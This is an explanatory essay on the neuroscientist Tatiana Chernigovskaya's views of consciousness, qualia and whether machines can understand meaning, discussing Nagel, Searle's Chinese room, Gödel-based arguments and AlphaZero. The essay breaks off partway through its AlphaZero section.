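# Tatiana Chernigovskaya on consciousness, qualia and whether machines can understand

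## Who Chernigovskaya is and which arguments about the mind she draws on

Tatiana Vladimirovna Chernigovskaya is a Russian neuroscientist and linguist who directs the Institute for Cognitive Studies at St Petersburg University. She studies how the brain produces language and thought. According to the university's biography, *Татьяна Владимировна Черниговская*, she graduated there in English philology, specialising in experimental phonetics. Until 1998 she worked at the Sechenov Institute of Evolutionary Physiology and Biochemistry, in laboratories studying bioacoustics, differences between the brain's hemispheres, and the comparative physiology of the senses. Her 1977 thesis for the candidate degree (roughly a PhD) was on how people hear slow changes of loudness in speech and other sounds. Kazan Federal University's *Tatyana Chernigovskaya* lists two higher doctorates, in biology and in philology.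 She earned both with one 1993 thesis on the evolution of language and cognition, which she defended in both linguistics and physiology.

Chernigovskaya has been a professor at St Petersburg since 1995 and initiated Russia's first master's programmes in psycholinguistics and in cognitive studies. Most Russians who know her name know it from lectures and television, and the Russian Academy of Sciences awarded her its gold medal for popularising science for 2017. CNews' *Цифровая подмена* (2026), an October article about fraudsters who use neural networks to fake her face and voice, reported that her lectures draw millions of views online. The university says the fakes contradict her views, so an unsourced clip is poor evidence of what she thinks. Her newest book, *Мозг и его «Я»* ("The Brain and Its Self"), written with the neurobiologist Konstantin Anokhin, came out in 2026. In a review of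 it, Троицкий вариант — Наука's *What is my mind?* (2026), Svetlana Yastrebova reports that Chernigovskaya and Anokhin end by equating the brain with the mind, and adds that nobody has managed to define "mind" unambiguously.

### Qualia and the questions around them

Chernigovskaya takes much of her vocabulary from a debate that English-speaking philosophers have carried on since the 1970s. Most of it already appears in *Нить Ариадны и пирожные «Мадлен»* ("Ariadne's Thread and the Madeleines"; Chernigovskaya, 2012), a magazine article she published a year before her book on Schrödinger's cat. In it she calls qualia almost the central problem in the study of consciousness. Qualia are the qualities of experience as felt by the person having it, such as the sourness you taste when you bite a lemon, as distinct from the acid a chemist can measure in it.

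The hard problem of consciousness, named by the philosopher David Chalmers, is the question of why experience accompanies physical processes in the brain at all. If you touch a hot pan, a physiologist can trace the signal from your skin to your spinal cord and brain, and explain why your hand jerks back and why you will be more careful tomorrow. It seems that all of this could happen without any pain, so why does it also hurt? Following the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, Chernigovskaya asks how physical phenomena give rise to subjective experience. She writes that describing neural processes and mental states side by side does not answer this question.

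The explanatory gap is the missing step between a full description of brain activity and an account of what it feels like. Someone born without a sense of smell could learn the chemistry of coffee and everything a coffee drinker's neurons do, and still not know what coffee smells like. This gap in explanation does not imply a matching gap in nature. In her article, Chernigovskaya says the gap exists because mental processes are not physical, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody can yet explain them physically. In the next paragraph, she grants that there are no grounds for denying that the physical accompanies the mental, and that the open question is how.

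The problem of other minds is how anyone can know that another being has experiences. A dentist who sees a patient flinch and hears a groan infers pain, but cannot feel the pain to check. Chernigovskaya holds that qualia differ between people as well as between species, and that behavioural methods do not detect them. If she is right about behavioural methods, odd or mechanical behaviour also cannot establish that a being has no experiences.

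### Nagel's bat

Chernigovskaya's 2012 article also uses the best-known illustration of these problems, from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel (1974) begins *What is it like to be a bat?* with the definition that an organism has conscious states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. He assumes that bats have conscious states because they are mammals. But most bats find their way by sonar, shrieking and using the echoes to work out the distance, size, shape and movement of things. Nagel sees no reason to think that this feels like anything a human has ever felt.

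Imagination doesn't help either. If you imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in your mouth at dusk and hanging by your feet in an attic all day, you learn only what it would be like for *you* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

This point about the limits of human imagination becomes a problem for science once Nagel adds that facts about experience belong to a type of viewpoint, which only a creature similar enough to the bat can take up. He allows that people can know a good deal about each other's experience because they are alike, but they know less where they differ more, as with someone deaf and blind from birth. Physical science gets its results by leaving particular viewpoints behind. A Martian without eyesight could understand lightning as a physical event, because there is more to lightning than how it looks. Physicists could identify sound with waves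 in the air because they left out how it sounds. But how an experience is for the subject is the very thing to explain, so leaving it out in order to be objective takes us further from understanding it.

Nagel thinks his argument shows that nobody at present has any conception of how physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, could be true. He warns against inferring that physicalism is false, so his conclusion is more modest than its reputation. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and Michael Gordon have since objected that ordinary sighted people do echolocate, mostly without noticing it. If they are right, bats were an unlucky choice of example, and people know their own experience less well than one might suppose. I think most readers would agree that the argument survives if there is any kind of experience whose point of view humans cannot adopt. In the preface to the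 fiftieth-anniversary reissue of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel notes that there is still no agreement on how to deal with these problems.

Nagel's 1974 paper mentions machines only in passing. He remarks that one could ascribe a person's functional states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. He presents this as a coherent supposition and gives no way to tell whether a particular robot fits that description.

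### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, asked whether a computer can understand meaning. His immediate target was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he leaves angrily without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could print "no", although this was not stated in the story. Some researchers concluded that such a computer literally understood the story. Searle called this position "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind.

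Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the characters by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the batches are a script with background knowledge, a story, and questions about the story, and he is handing back answers. After some practice his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand any Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand either. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees (he understands English better than French, and French better than German) but insists that the computer's understanding is "zero".

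The argument is easier to examine as premises and a conclusion. Searle gave it this form in 1984, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts:

1. Programs are purely syntactic. They consist of rules for handling signs by their form.
2. Minds have semantic contents. Thoughts mean something and are about something.
3. Syntax is not by itself sufficient for semantics.
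4. So running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

Searle used the room to support premise 3. He concluded that a machine could not think merely by running the right program. People often quote this conclusion as "machines cannot think", which he denied. He took brains to be machines that think, and he allowed that another machine with the same causal powers could think too.

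Many of Searle's early critics gave what he calls the systems reply. They argued that the man in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stored characters. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and characters and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still would not understand Chinese.

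This answer is weaker than it looks. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied at once with Stevenson's story of two personalities in one body. In McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the man is Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head is Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde knows no Chinese, but Jekyll may know it if he meets the other conditions for understanding. The philosopher David Cole later developed a similar point by asking what happens when people outside ask the room personal questions, such as what it had for breakfast. The Chinese answers would not be Searle's, and would not reflect his memories or opinions. If anyone understands Chinese here, it is someone other than Searle, and his own failure to understand is no evidence about that someone. These arguments don't show that there is a second mind in the room, only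 that Searle cannot rule one out by introspection.

Defenders of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but argue that one with cameras, wheels and arms could learn what a hamburger is roughly as a child does. Searle answered by adding a ticker tape to the room. The tape carries digits from a video camera, and the man follows further rules for handling them but still understands nothing. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation, objected that a man handling tape may be the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, but that this doesn't show every kind is wrong. Many philosophers hold that words get their meaning partly from such causal connections, and for them the robot reply still stands.

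In the brain-simulator reply to Searle, the program copies a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. Searle replaced the rulebook with water pipes and valves laid out like the neurons, and had the man open and close the valves. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that a simulated brain is no more a brain than a simulated storm is wet. In the original room he could report from the inside that he did not understand, but here he relies on the feeling that plumbing cannot think. Someone who had never encountered a brain might feel the same about neurons. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made this point with an analogy. A man waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be an electromagnetic wave. He is wrong, and sees nothing because he waves the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light.

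Searle replied more briefly to critics who brought up other minds. They asked why, if we credit other people with understanding because of how they talk, we shouldn't do the same for a computer that talks equally well. He replied that the issue was what we attribute to people, not how we know they have it. This leaves a puzzle about evolution. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so it could never have favoured a creature that understands over one that merely processes signs if the two would behave alike in all circumstances.

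More than forty years on, philosophers still disagree about whether the argument is sound. Part of the dispute concerns premise 1. A program on a shelf is pure syntax, but a running computer is a physical system with causes and effects. Chalmers parodied the step from program to running computer by arguing that recipes are syntactic and syntax does not suffice for crumbliness, so following a recipe cannot produce a crumbly cake. The other part concerns what Searle assumes about biology. Myronenko (2026), in *Архітектоніка «Китайської кімнати»* ("The Architectonics of the 'Chinese Room'"), finds that much of the argument's persuasive force comes from an unstated assumption that only biological brains produce consciousness. He agrees with Searle that manipulating symbols does not yield a grasp of what they refer to, but holds that understanding might still emerge as a new property of a very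 complex system. His conclusion seems fair. The thought experiment makes it hard to believe that following rules must produce understanding, but it leaves open whether some systems that follow rules also understand.

### Intelligence, understanding and experience

People who doubt that machines have minds may mean that machines lack intelligence, understanding or experience. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and adapt, which one can test by performance. Alan Turing's conversation test of 1950 concerns intelligence, and Myronenko points out that Turing deliberately replaced the word "thinking" with the narrower "intelligence". Searle's room concerns understanding, which a machine lacks if its signs have no meaning for it. Nagel's bat concerns experience, which a machine lacks if there is nothing it is like to be that machine.

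Each step from one of these claims to the next needs an extra premise, and there are objections to each premise.

| From "it lacks…" | to "it lacks…" | Premise needed | What speaks against the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| intelligence | understanding | Whatever understands is also good at solving problems | A toddler understands "no" and can solve very little |
| intelligence | experience | Only clever creatures feel | Chernigovskaya treats it as an open question whether shrimps and oysters have qualia |
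| understanding | intelligence | A correct solution counts only if the solver grasps its meaning | A chess program beats the world champion whether or not the moves mean anything to it |
| understanding | experience | Feeling depends on grasping signs | A newborn feels hunger before it knows any word |
| experience | understanding | Nothing has meaning for a being that cannot be conscious | On causal theories of meaning, a state can represent a bird because birds reliably cause it |
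| experience | intelligence | Solving problems requires feeling | Nagel's robots behave like people and experience nothing |

Philosophers disagree most about the step from no experience to no understanding. Searle came to accept it, and in 2010 he restated the conclusion of the Chinese room as one about consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1980 argument does not directly support the restated conclusion. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer "12", but you consciously seemed to hear a question about 10 and 14. Searle's followers have to say that you didn't understand the question, even if you reliably give the right answers. Those who say you did understand it take understanding to depend on what you can do with the words, whatever goes on in your consciousness.

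Chernigovskaya distinguishes understanding from experience at least some of the time. She takes up Searle's argument in her work of 2020–2021, and its central distinction recurs in her remarks at a Moscow conference on AI and consciousness. According to RIA Novosti's *The gap between AI and natural intelligence remains unbridged*, she said there that humans think semantically and pragmatically as well as syntactically, "whereas AI thinks only syntactically". After making this claim about understanding, she warned of a moral crisis if artificial systems ever acquire qualia, thereby treating experience as a further step.

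Chernigovskaya differs from Searle in two respects, however. She counts the lack of a body among the things that separate AI from people, which is close to the robot reply that he rejected. She also said that the gap in meaning had not been bridged "yet", and called that the key word. But if Searle's third premise is true and syntax cannot suffice for semantics, a better program will be no closer to understanding than a worse one. To defend the "yet", Chernigovskaya needs either a future machine that has more to it than its program or a reason to think that this premise is false.

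## 2012–2013: consciousness, qualia and language in her book on Schrödinger's cat

Chernigovskaya had set out much of the case behind these remarks by 2013, when she published *Чеширская улыбка кота Шрёдингера: язык и сознание* ("The Cheshire Smile of Schrödinger's Cat: Language and Consciousness"). The 448-page book includes many of her papers on hearing, language and the brain. She explains the title in her introduction. In a thought experiment by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, a cat sits in a closed box with a radioactive nucleus and a container of poison gas. The nucleus has a 50 per cent chance of decaying, which would release the gas. According to quantum mechanics, an unobserved nucleus is in a mixture of decayed and undecayed states, so the cat would have to be alive and dead at once. Yet anyone who opens the box finds the cat either alive or dead.

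The smile belongs to Lewis Carroll's Cheshire Cat, which fades until only its grin is left. Chernigovskaya uses it to represent the meanings of words, which people assign by convention and which can shift or disappear. She adds that language and consciousness also seem to flicker and dissolve as researchers examine them more closely, and wonders whether observing them picks out one version of them. Most of her argument doesn't depend on this analogy with physics, and the part that does is the weakest.

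### Language as an interface

Chernigovskaya starts from the hypothesis that language is the interface between brain, consciousness and world. An interface lets two systems that work differently exchange something, as a screen lets you use a computer without knowing the voltages inside it. People find out how their minds have sorted the world largely by putting it into words, because they can't observe meanings in the electrical and chemical activity of their own brains. Words also make private experience "objective", in her term. For example, once you say that the soup is too salty, someone else can disagree.

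Languages remain ambiguous, though one might expect a system for exchanging meanings to lose its ambiguity over time. Chernigovskaya cites research by Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson on several languages, in which the shortest and most frequent words had the most meanings. Using "run" for athletes, rivers and stockings is efficient because listeners can work out the sense from the situation. She suggests that Noam Chomsky may therefore be right that language developed mainly to structure thought, with communication as a by-product. But this efficiency would be just as useful in a code that developed for communication, so ambiguity is poor evidence for Chomsky's view.

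This is the background to her remark that in human language, unlike computer languages, "1 ≠ 1". She means that a sign need not have the same value each time someone uses it. "Fine" is good news from a doctor reading your test results, but probably not from your partner at the end of an argument. The designers of a programming language fix in advance what each expression does, including how the surrounding code affects it. Her contrast is fair, but it doesn't settle what computers can do. A program written in rigid code can take a conversation as input and use the earlier sentences to choose between senses of "fine". That still leaves Searle's question of whether the program understands the word.

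In the 2012 article, however, Chernigovskaya writes that consciousness is not tied to verbal language, since people with aphasia, who have lost speech through brain damage, can keep their other mental functions and even their creativity.

### The missing observer and the reader in the brain

Chernigovskaya takes from Schrödinger, who had been a leading expert on colour vision, the idea that scientists reached their "moderately satisfactory" picture of the world only by removing themselves from it and becoming outside observers. The resulting picture is cold, colourless and mute. This idea is close to Nagel's point about objectivity. Chernigovskaya concludes that a model of the world without sensations is inadequate. Such a model is certainly incomplete but, like a road map that omits hills, it may still be right about everything it covers.

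She also presents a paradox, which she later credited to the philosopher Vladislav Lektorsky: the brain is in the world, and the world is in the brain. The brain is one physical object among others, yet everything people know about physical objects depends on what their brains construct. Hallucinations show that the brain can do this without input from the senses. Much of the paradox disappears once we distinguish the world from a representation of it. A photograph of St Petersburg can lie in a drawer in St Petersburg. But a photograph needs someone to look at it, and Chernigovskaya is troubled by the question of who reads the brain's representations. She writes that the "texts" of neural networks evidently have an addressee who interprets them, or at least reads them.

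Her answer in 2012 was "I", meaning a mental subject, not a physical object. But a reader inside the head would presumably need its own inner process to read, then a further reader for that process, and so on without end. Philosophers call such an imaginary inner reader a homunculus. Chernigovskaya had moved away from this answer by 2013, when she wrote in her essay *Это не я — это мой мозг...* ("It's Not Me, It's My Brain...") that the neural network apparently reads its own texts. She asked the question again in a 2021 paper, *Нейронаука в поисках смыслов* ("Neuroscience in Search of Meanings"), and answered that the reader is the human brain itself.

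This stops the regress, but it makes her contrast with machines harder to defend. If the brain needs no separate reader, perhaps "reading" a signal is just other parts of the brain's network responding to it in the right way. Parts of an artificial network respond to each other's signals too. Chernigovskaya would have to explain what the brain's way of responding has that the artificial network's lacks.

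### What behaviour can show

Chernigovskaya says that qualia differ between species and between people because their brains differ as well as their senses. Some animals detect magnetic fields or polarised light, but even when two creatures receive the same signals, different brains turn them into different experiences.

Chernigovskaya, whose first thesis was on hearing, says that measuring sensory thresholds can't tell us how these experiences compare, because it gives only a scale parallel to words and qualia. To measure a hearing threshold, an experimenter plays a tone, raises the volume in small steps, and records when the listener first hears it. Two people may both detect the tone at ten decibels, but this doesn't show whether it sounds the same to them. The scale is still useful because it shows which differences a listener can notice and in what order.

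Her claim that behavioural methods do not detect qualia seems to conflict with the opening of the 2012 article, where she praises the neurophysiologist Joseph Bogen for comparing consciousness to the wind, which you can't see or catch, though you can see the trees bend. She also says that consciousness influences behaviour, and if it does, behaviour must be some evidence of it. The two claims are compatible if she means that behaviour gives clues but no proof, because something other than consciousness might have caused it.

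In the 2013 essay, Chernigovskaya describes robots that make up for impaired movement by continually remodelling themselves, and asks whether this means they are self-aware. It doesn't, but clumsy movement wouldn't show that they lack self-awareness either. In 2012 she had written that a subjective world is exactly what distinguishes a human from a cyborg. She repeated the sentence in the essay and added "For now." Unless there is some other reason to deny that machines have experiences, her view of behavioural methods supports only the conclusion that nobody knows whether they do, and so neither version of her sentence.

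### The role of the body

Embodiment, the dependence of thought on having a particular kind of body, might be such a reason. Chernigovskaya argues in the introduction that to communicate, two sides need both a common set of signs and similar ideas of the physical and mental world. She thinks these ideas depend heavily on the body. A robot assistant that carries out simple commands can do without them. But she writes that anyone planning an intelligence comparable to a human one should remember that human thinking includes not only calculation but also art and spiritual life, which rest largely on "the bodiliness in which we exist".

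She doesn't spell out the steps, but an example suggests what they might be. Knowing what a heavy suitcase feels like helps you understand what someone means by a heavy heart. A machine that has never lifted anything could connect "heavy" only with other words.

This is a reasonable argument that a machine without a body would not think quite as people do, but a poor one that it would have no mind. Chernigovskaya follows the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each kind of creature lives in its own world, or *Umwelt*. In 2012 she wrote that different bodies give different pictures of the world. By that reasoning, a machine with an unusual body might have an unusual picture of the world. The argument also does not rule out human-like thought in a robot whose body is enough like ours.

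### What Gödel proved

Her other reason for doubt is that the mind is not an algorithm, a procedure that a machine could follow step by step. Here she appeals to the logician Kurt Gödel, whose results concern formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a machine can check whether any given proof follows them. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Gödel's theorems, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, are roughly these:

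- **First incompleteness theorem.** If a formal system *F* is consistent and can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, there are statements in its language that *F* can neither prove nor disprove.
- **Second incompleteness theorem.** Such a system *F* cannot prove that *F* is consistent.

To prove the first theorem, Gödel constructed a statement *G* of arithmetic that in effect means "*G* is not provable in *F*". Suppose that *F* proves only truths. If *F* proved *G*, then *G* would be false, and *F* would have proved a falsehood. So *F* does not prove *G*, which means *G* is true.

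In her introduction, Chernigovskaya instead writes that the completeness or incompleteness of *any* system of axioms cannot be proved within that system, so deduction is too weak to describe complex systems such as the brain. She seems to have confused the two theorems, since the property *F* cannot prove of itself is consistency. The theorems also don't apply to every system. Alfred Tarski showed that the standard elementary theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, is complete, and so is elementary Euclidean geometry. Nor does a system have to be complex to be incomplete. Robinson arithmetic is incomplete and has only seven axioms.

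In the 2012 article, she asks whether Gödel was right to "ban" a system from studying itself. Gödel imposed no such ban, and his proof works because arithmetic can describe its own proofs, which is a kind of self-study. His second theorem shows only that such a system, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. In any case, neuroscientists study the brain by scanning other people, not by deducing facts from a fixed list of axioms.

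The 2013 essay has a better version, in which Chernigovskaya says that a formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot be both complete and consistent. This is right for systems with checkable axioms. She then concludes from it that no set of rules can capture intuition and understanding, but that step needs a further argument, which she takes from the physicist Roger Penrose.

### Penrose's argument and quantum physics

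The philosopher J. R. Lucas published an argument of this kind in 1961. Penrose's version of 1994, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system *F* captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So *F* is sound, and so is *F′*, which is *F* plus the assumption that I am *F*.
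3. I therefore know that the Gödel statement of *F′* is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, *F′* cannot establish that statement.
5. But if I am *F*, then I am also *F′*, so I both can and cannot establish it. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

Most critics attack step 2 by asking how I know that my reasoning is sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Penrose replies that such slips don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them and only their "unassailable" conclusions count. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objects that Penrose never makes clear what "unassailable" means. The second incompleteness theorem also implies that people could not prove their own consistency if they were formal systems, so a defender of the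 computer view would expect our failure to do so. A. Hutton argued in 1976 that there is always some chance that we are inconsistent, so nobody is entitled to assert that we are consistent. Chernigovskaya lists Hutton's paper as further reading in 2012, but she doesn't answer it there or in the essay.

Paul Benacerraf pointed out that the mind might run on a formal system so complicated that no one could write down its Gödel statement. Chernigovskaya's point about complexity could therefore support the opposite conclusion, since a very complex brain could be a machine that cannot recognise itself as one. In one place in the essay, she blurs the distinction between complex computation and something that is not computation. She reports that for Penrose the brain works like a computer, only one too complex for scientists to imitate, but he holds that understanding is not computation at all,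 however complex.

Gödel claimed less than many who cite him. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thinks that Gödel privately rejected the second option, but the incompleteness theorems don't rule it out. Koellner, in *Mechanism, I*, also finds that Gödel did not argue from the theorems that the mind cannot be mechanised. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, agrees that the theorems alone don't show this, and Raatikainen lists many logicians who have found such arguments flawed.

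Penrose needs something in the brain that no computer could reproduce, so he proposes quantum processes in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside cells. Chernigovskaya adds the mathematician Yuri Manin's suggestion that the brain may work outside Gödel's limits if they apply only to deterministic reasoning. But if it does, she can no longer use those limits to show that the brain cannot understand itself.

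Known quantum processes are not enough for Penrose's purpose anyway, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though often very slowly. He needs new physics that no computer can simulate. The brain also seems too warm and floppy for delicate quantum effects to influence how neurons fire. Even if they did, there would still be Chalmers's question of why quantum events in microtubules should produce experience any more than computation does. David Dubrovsky, a Russian philosopher whom Chernigovskaya often cites, concludes in *Критический анализ теории сознания Пенроуза–Хамероффа* ("A Critical Analysis of the Penrose–Hameroff Theory of Consciousness") that the theory gained no significant support in more than twenty years. A. Y. Storozhuk argues in *Нужна ли квантовая механика для объяснения работы мозга?* (2018; "Do We Need Quantum Mechanics to Explain How the Brain Works?") that the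 brain's complexity could make it unpredictable enough without quantum mechanics.

Chernigovskaya has better evidence that the brain is unlike the computers of 2013. A computer of that time typically looked up a memory by its address. People follow associations, take different routes to the same memory on different days, and come across things they weren't looking for. They manage with vague descriptions, and they have to learn formal logic as a special skill. She also doubts that a program could be funny, because a joke has to be unexpected. These differences are real, but they don't show that no algorithm could do the same. In *Нейронаука в поисках смыслов* she keeps the conclusion but drops the argument from Gödel. She says that the brain is not built like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), and that its highest achievements in art and science are not algorithmic.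 Her other paper of that year, *Еще раз о мозге и семиозисе* ("Once More on the Brain and Semiosis"), makes the more modest claim that meanings matter more than the algorithm. One can accept that even if the brain does run an algorithm, because knowing how the algorithm works may not tell us what a thought means.

### The 2015 review

Two psychologists at the Russian Academy of Sciences, E. A. Sergienko and Y. I. Alexandrov, reviewed the book in *Психологический журнал* in 2015. They admired it, mainly for her work on language and the brain. Her studies of children with language disorders and adults with aphasia fitted neither of the main models of language. One model divides language into separate built-in modules, and the other treats it as the product of a single learning network. She proposed combining the two. The reviewers also endorsed her refusal to look for a "language gene" or to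 assign complex abilities to single spots in the brain. They gave special weight to her rejection of the simple contrast between "left brain" and "right brain" because she had done important experiments on it herself.

The reviewers' objections were mild. Chernigovskaya had written that the fashion for such two-way contrasts was long over, and they thought this too optimistic, since psychologists, teachers and journalists still used them. She had also found similar patterns of development in the body's regulation of water and salt, in natural language and in programming languages. The reviewers singled out this comparison for praise, but found the similarity unsurprising for programming languages, which people make according to their own principles. They would also have added selection to her list of evolutionary principles.

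They did not test her arguments about machines. They quoted without objection her statement, late in the book, that neither the brain nor language can be adequately modelled "for fundamental reasons".

### If consciousness is a function of complexity

That statement is hard to square with a forecast in the introduction to the same book. Chernigovskaya writes that if consciousness, however we define it, is a function of complexity, then artificial intelligence with goals, plans and emotions, including egoism, will appear in the foreseeable future. She does not say whether consciousness is a function of complexity, though a few pages earlier she says the growing hope that artificial systems will match or surpass human cognition is unjustified, and remarks that nobody has yet seen an artificial Mozart or Shakespeare. People who summarise her as holding that machines can never have minds leave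 the forecast out.

Her other writing of the time doesn't settle the matter. In the 2013 essay, she says that the brain will resist adequate modelling "at least" for the foreseeable future, which is a weaker claim than "for fundamental reasons". But in the same essay she writes "no, never" about reproducing Mozart or Pushkin in a machine.

How alarming her forecast is depends on what she means by complexity. If she means the number of parts and connections, engineers can keep adding them, and consciousness requires neither a human body nor a non-algorithmic process. If a system needs a body and a history like ours to count as complex, the forecast is much less alarming, but "complexity" then just means everything she thinks machines lack. According to Storozhuk, Lucas also held that complexity gives a system qualities that its original parts do not have, so even the founder of the Gödel argument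 left open the possibility that complexity could produce consciousness.

A machine's behaviour would show whether it had goals and plans, but a machine might act as if it were afraid or selfish without feeling anything. If behavioural methods cannot reveal experience, as Chernigovskaya holds, people could watch such a machine for years and still not know whether the part of her forecast about emotions had come true.

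## 2020–2021: why she holds that brain data and game-playing programs do not explain meaning

Chernigovskaya doubts that looking inside a machine, or even a human brain, is enough to show whether it feels anything. In two 2021 papers in the philosophy journal *Вопросы философии* (Voprosy Filosofii), she argues that neuroscientists who record neurons and scan brains miss what thoughts mean. The first, *Нейронаука в поисках смыслов*, is subtitled "Brain as Baroque?" The second, *Еще раз о мозге и семиозисе*, subtitled "Can One Find a Point in Neural Networks?", also discusses programs that play chess and go.

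### What a brain scan leaves out

Chernigovskaya first made this complaint in a two-page lecture text, *Нейрофизиология в поисках смыслов* (2020) ("Neurophysiology in Search of Meanings"). She writes that for decades scientists have treated the brain as a "bio-automaton" that takes in information, processes it and reacts. They collect facts about neurons, then about groups and networks of them, and hope that the building will put itself together. She thinks this approach is plainly failing, "but habits are stronger than reason". She asks what question is answered by knowing that a brain shows a certain pattern of activity during a certain task.

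Suppose two people in scanners read the sentence "I walked to the bank". One thinks of money and the other of a river. The images may show the same language areas active in both, so the researcher can see where reading happens but not what either reader understood. In the 2013 essay, Chernigovskaya had said that such techniques give "addresses" when we would like explanations.

A finer scan might show a difference between the two readers, but the researcher would have to ask them to learn that one pattern goes with money and the other with rivers. So Chernigovskaya is right that researchers can't learn meanings from neural data alone. But once enough people have reported their thoughts, a researcher might recognise a new instance of a pattern without asking.

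Chernigovskaya sometimes makes a stronger claim. The English abstract of the baroque paper ends with the sentence "It is wrong to study neuronets to understand the mind." But in the paper itself she recommends combining neuroscience with the humanities, and in its successor she relies on brain data, citing a bundle of nerve fibres between the temporal and frontal lobes as part of a pathway that processes the meaning of language. She also describes using eye-tracking to record how people interpret a text as they read.

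Her other objections concern how neuroscientists choose their subjects. For ethical reasons they can seldom record single neurons in people, so they do most of these experiments on animals and extrapolate. Chernigovskaya grants that the parts are similar or even identical, but thinks that human neurons form networks of a different kind. She also objects to averaging, because no two people have the same neural network and an average hides differences of culture and personal history. These are good reasons to study more humans, and to study them one at a time, but they don't show that we can never learn about meaning from experiments.

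### Anokhin's cognitome

Konstantin Anokhin, her later co-author, has a theory meant to fill part of this gap. Neuroscientists call a map of the brain's physical connections a "connectome". Anokhin's "cognitome" is all of an individual's experience, including qualia, and he proposes to read it as geneticists read a genome. In Chernigovskaya's account, its basic units are groups of neurons that become active together, and concepts are networks of such networks. The groups that respond to your grandmother's voice, her kitchen and the smell of her soup might together form part of your concept of her.

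Chernigovskaya adopts the term, but asks how the model relates to memory, attention, language and metaphor. Anokhin includes qualia in the cognitome by definition, so even a complete map of it would leave the hard problem open. He treats that problem separately from the problem of mind and brain, but Chernigovskaya still thinks his approach has limits, because it cannot fully explain her old paradox of the brain in the world and the world in the brain.

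### Art as evidence about the brain

Chernigovskaya proposes starting with the best things human brains have produced, rather than with the brain itself. An archaeologist can infer from a stone axe what its maker must have been able to plan. She wants researchers to study paintings, music and poems in the same way, and to read artists' letters, diaries and drafts, which show a thought taking shape.

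She uses the baroque as a model of how the brain works. The word may derive from the Portuguese for an irregular pearl. A pearl needs something foreign, such as a grain of sand, to form around, and great art often begins with a broken rule. She suggests that a "good brain" is similar. Caravaggio picks faces out of the darkness with a beam of light, much as attention picks out your name in a noisy room. She describes Renaissance art as static, flat, clear, rational and linear, and likens the brain instead to baroque art, which she describes as moving, deep, blurred, irrational and "holographic".

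This is a vivid description of attention but poor evidence about the brain. Renaissance painters had human brains too, so if a Caravaggio shows that the brain works by dramatic selection, a calm and symmetrical Raphael should show that it works by order. Chernigovskaya gives no rule for choosing between them. Her list is also a two-way contrast, and in her book she had declared such contrasts out of fashion.

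She does better in the second paper, where she treats many artistic styles as a record of what brains can do. Surrealists combine things that never occur together, some painters give up recognisable forms, and composers play with time and choreographers with gravity. A neuroscientist could take these as a list of abilities to explain. Explaining them would still require experiments, since a critic's account of how Caravaggio's mind worked can be wrong.

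The archaeological method also poses a problem for her claims about machines. Archaeologists infer a mind from an axe because they know of nothing mindless that makes axes. If a program can paint a picture that looks like a human one, then either the program has a mind or a picture is no longer proof of one. Chernigovskaya takes the second view, so she has to explain what the human picture has that the program's lacks, and she can't find it by examining the pictures.

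### AlphaZero and intuition

Game-playing programs had not worried her much in 2013. She wrote that IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but that chess was only a game and the machine had won by running through possible moves. She quoted another champion, Vladimir Kramnik, who said that people still had a chance because they can choose which lines to calculate rather than calculating all of them. She added that this comfort would not last long. In her view, engineers could model only the brain's calculating side, while its intuitive side produced the creative breakthroughs.

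DeepMind's program AlphaZero took away that comfort. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and then beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. Chernigovskaya reports that Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80,000. AlphaZero needed fewer because its neural network had learned to estimate which moves were worth examining, so it chose which lines to calculate, as Kramnik said people do.

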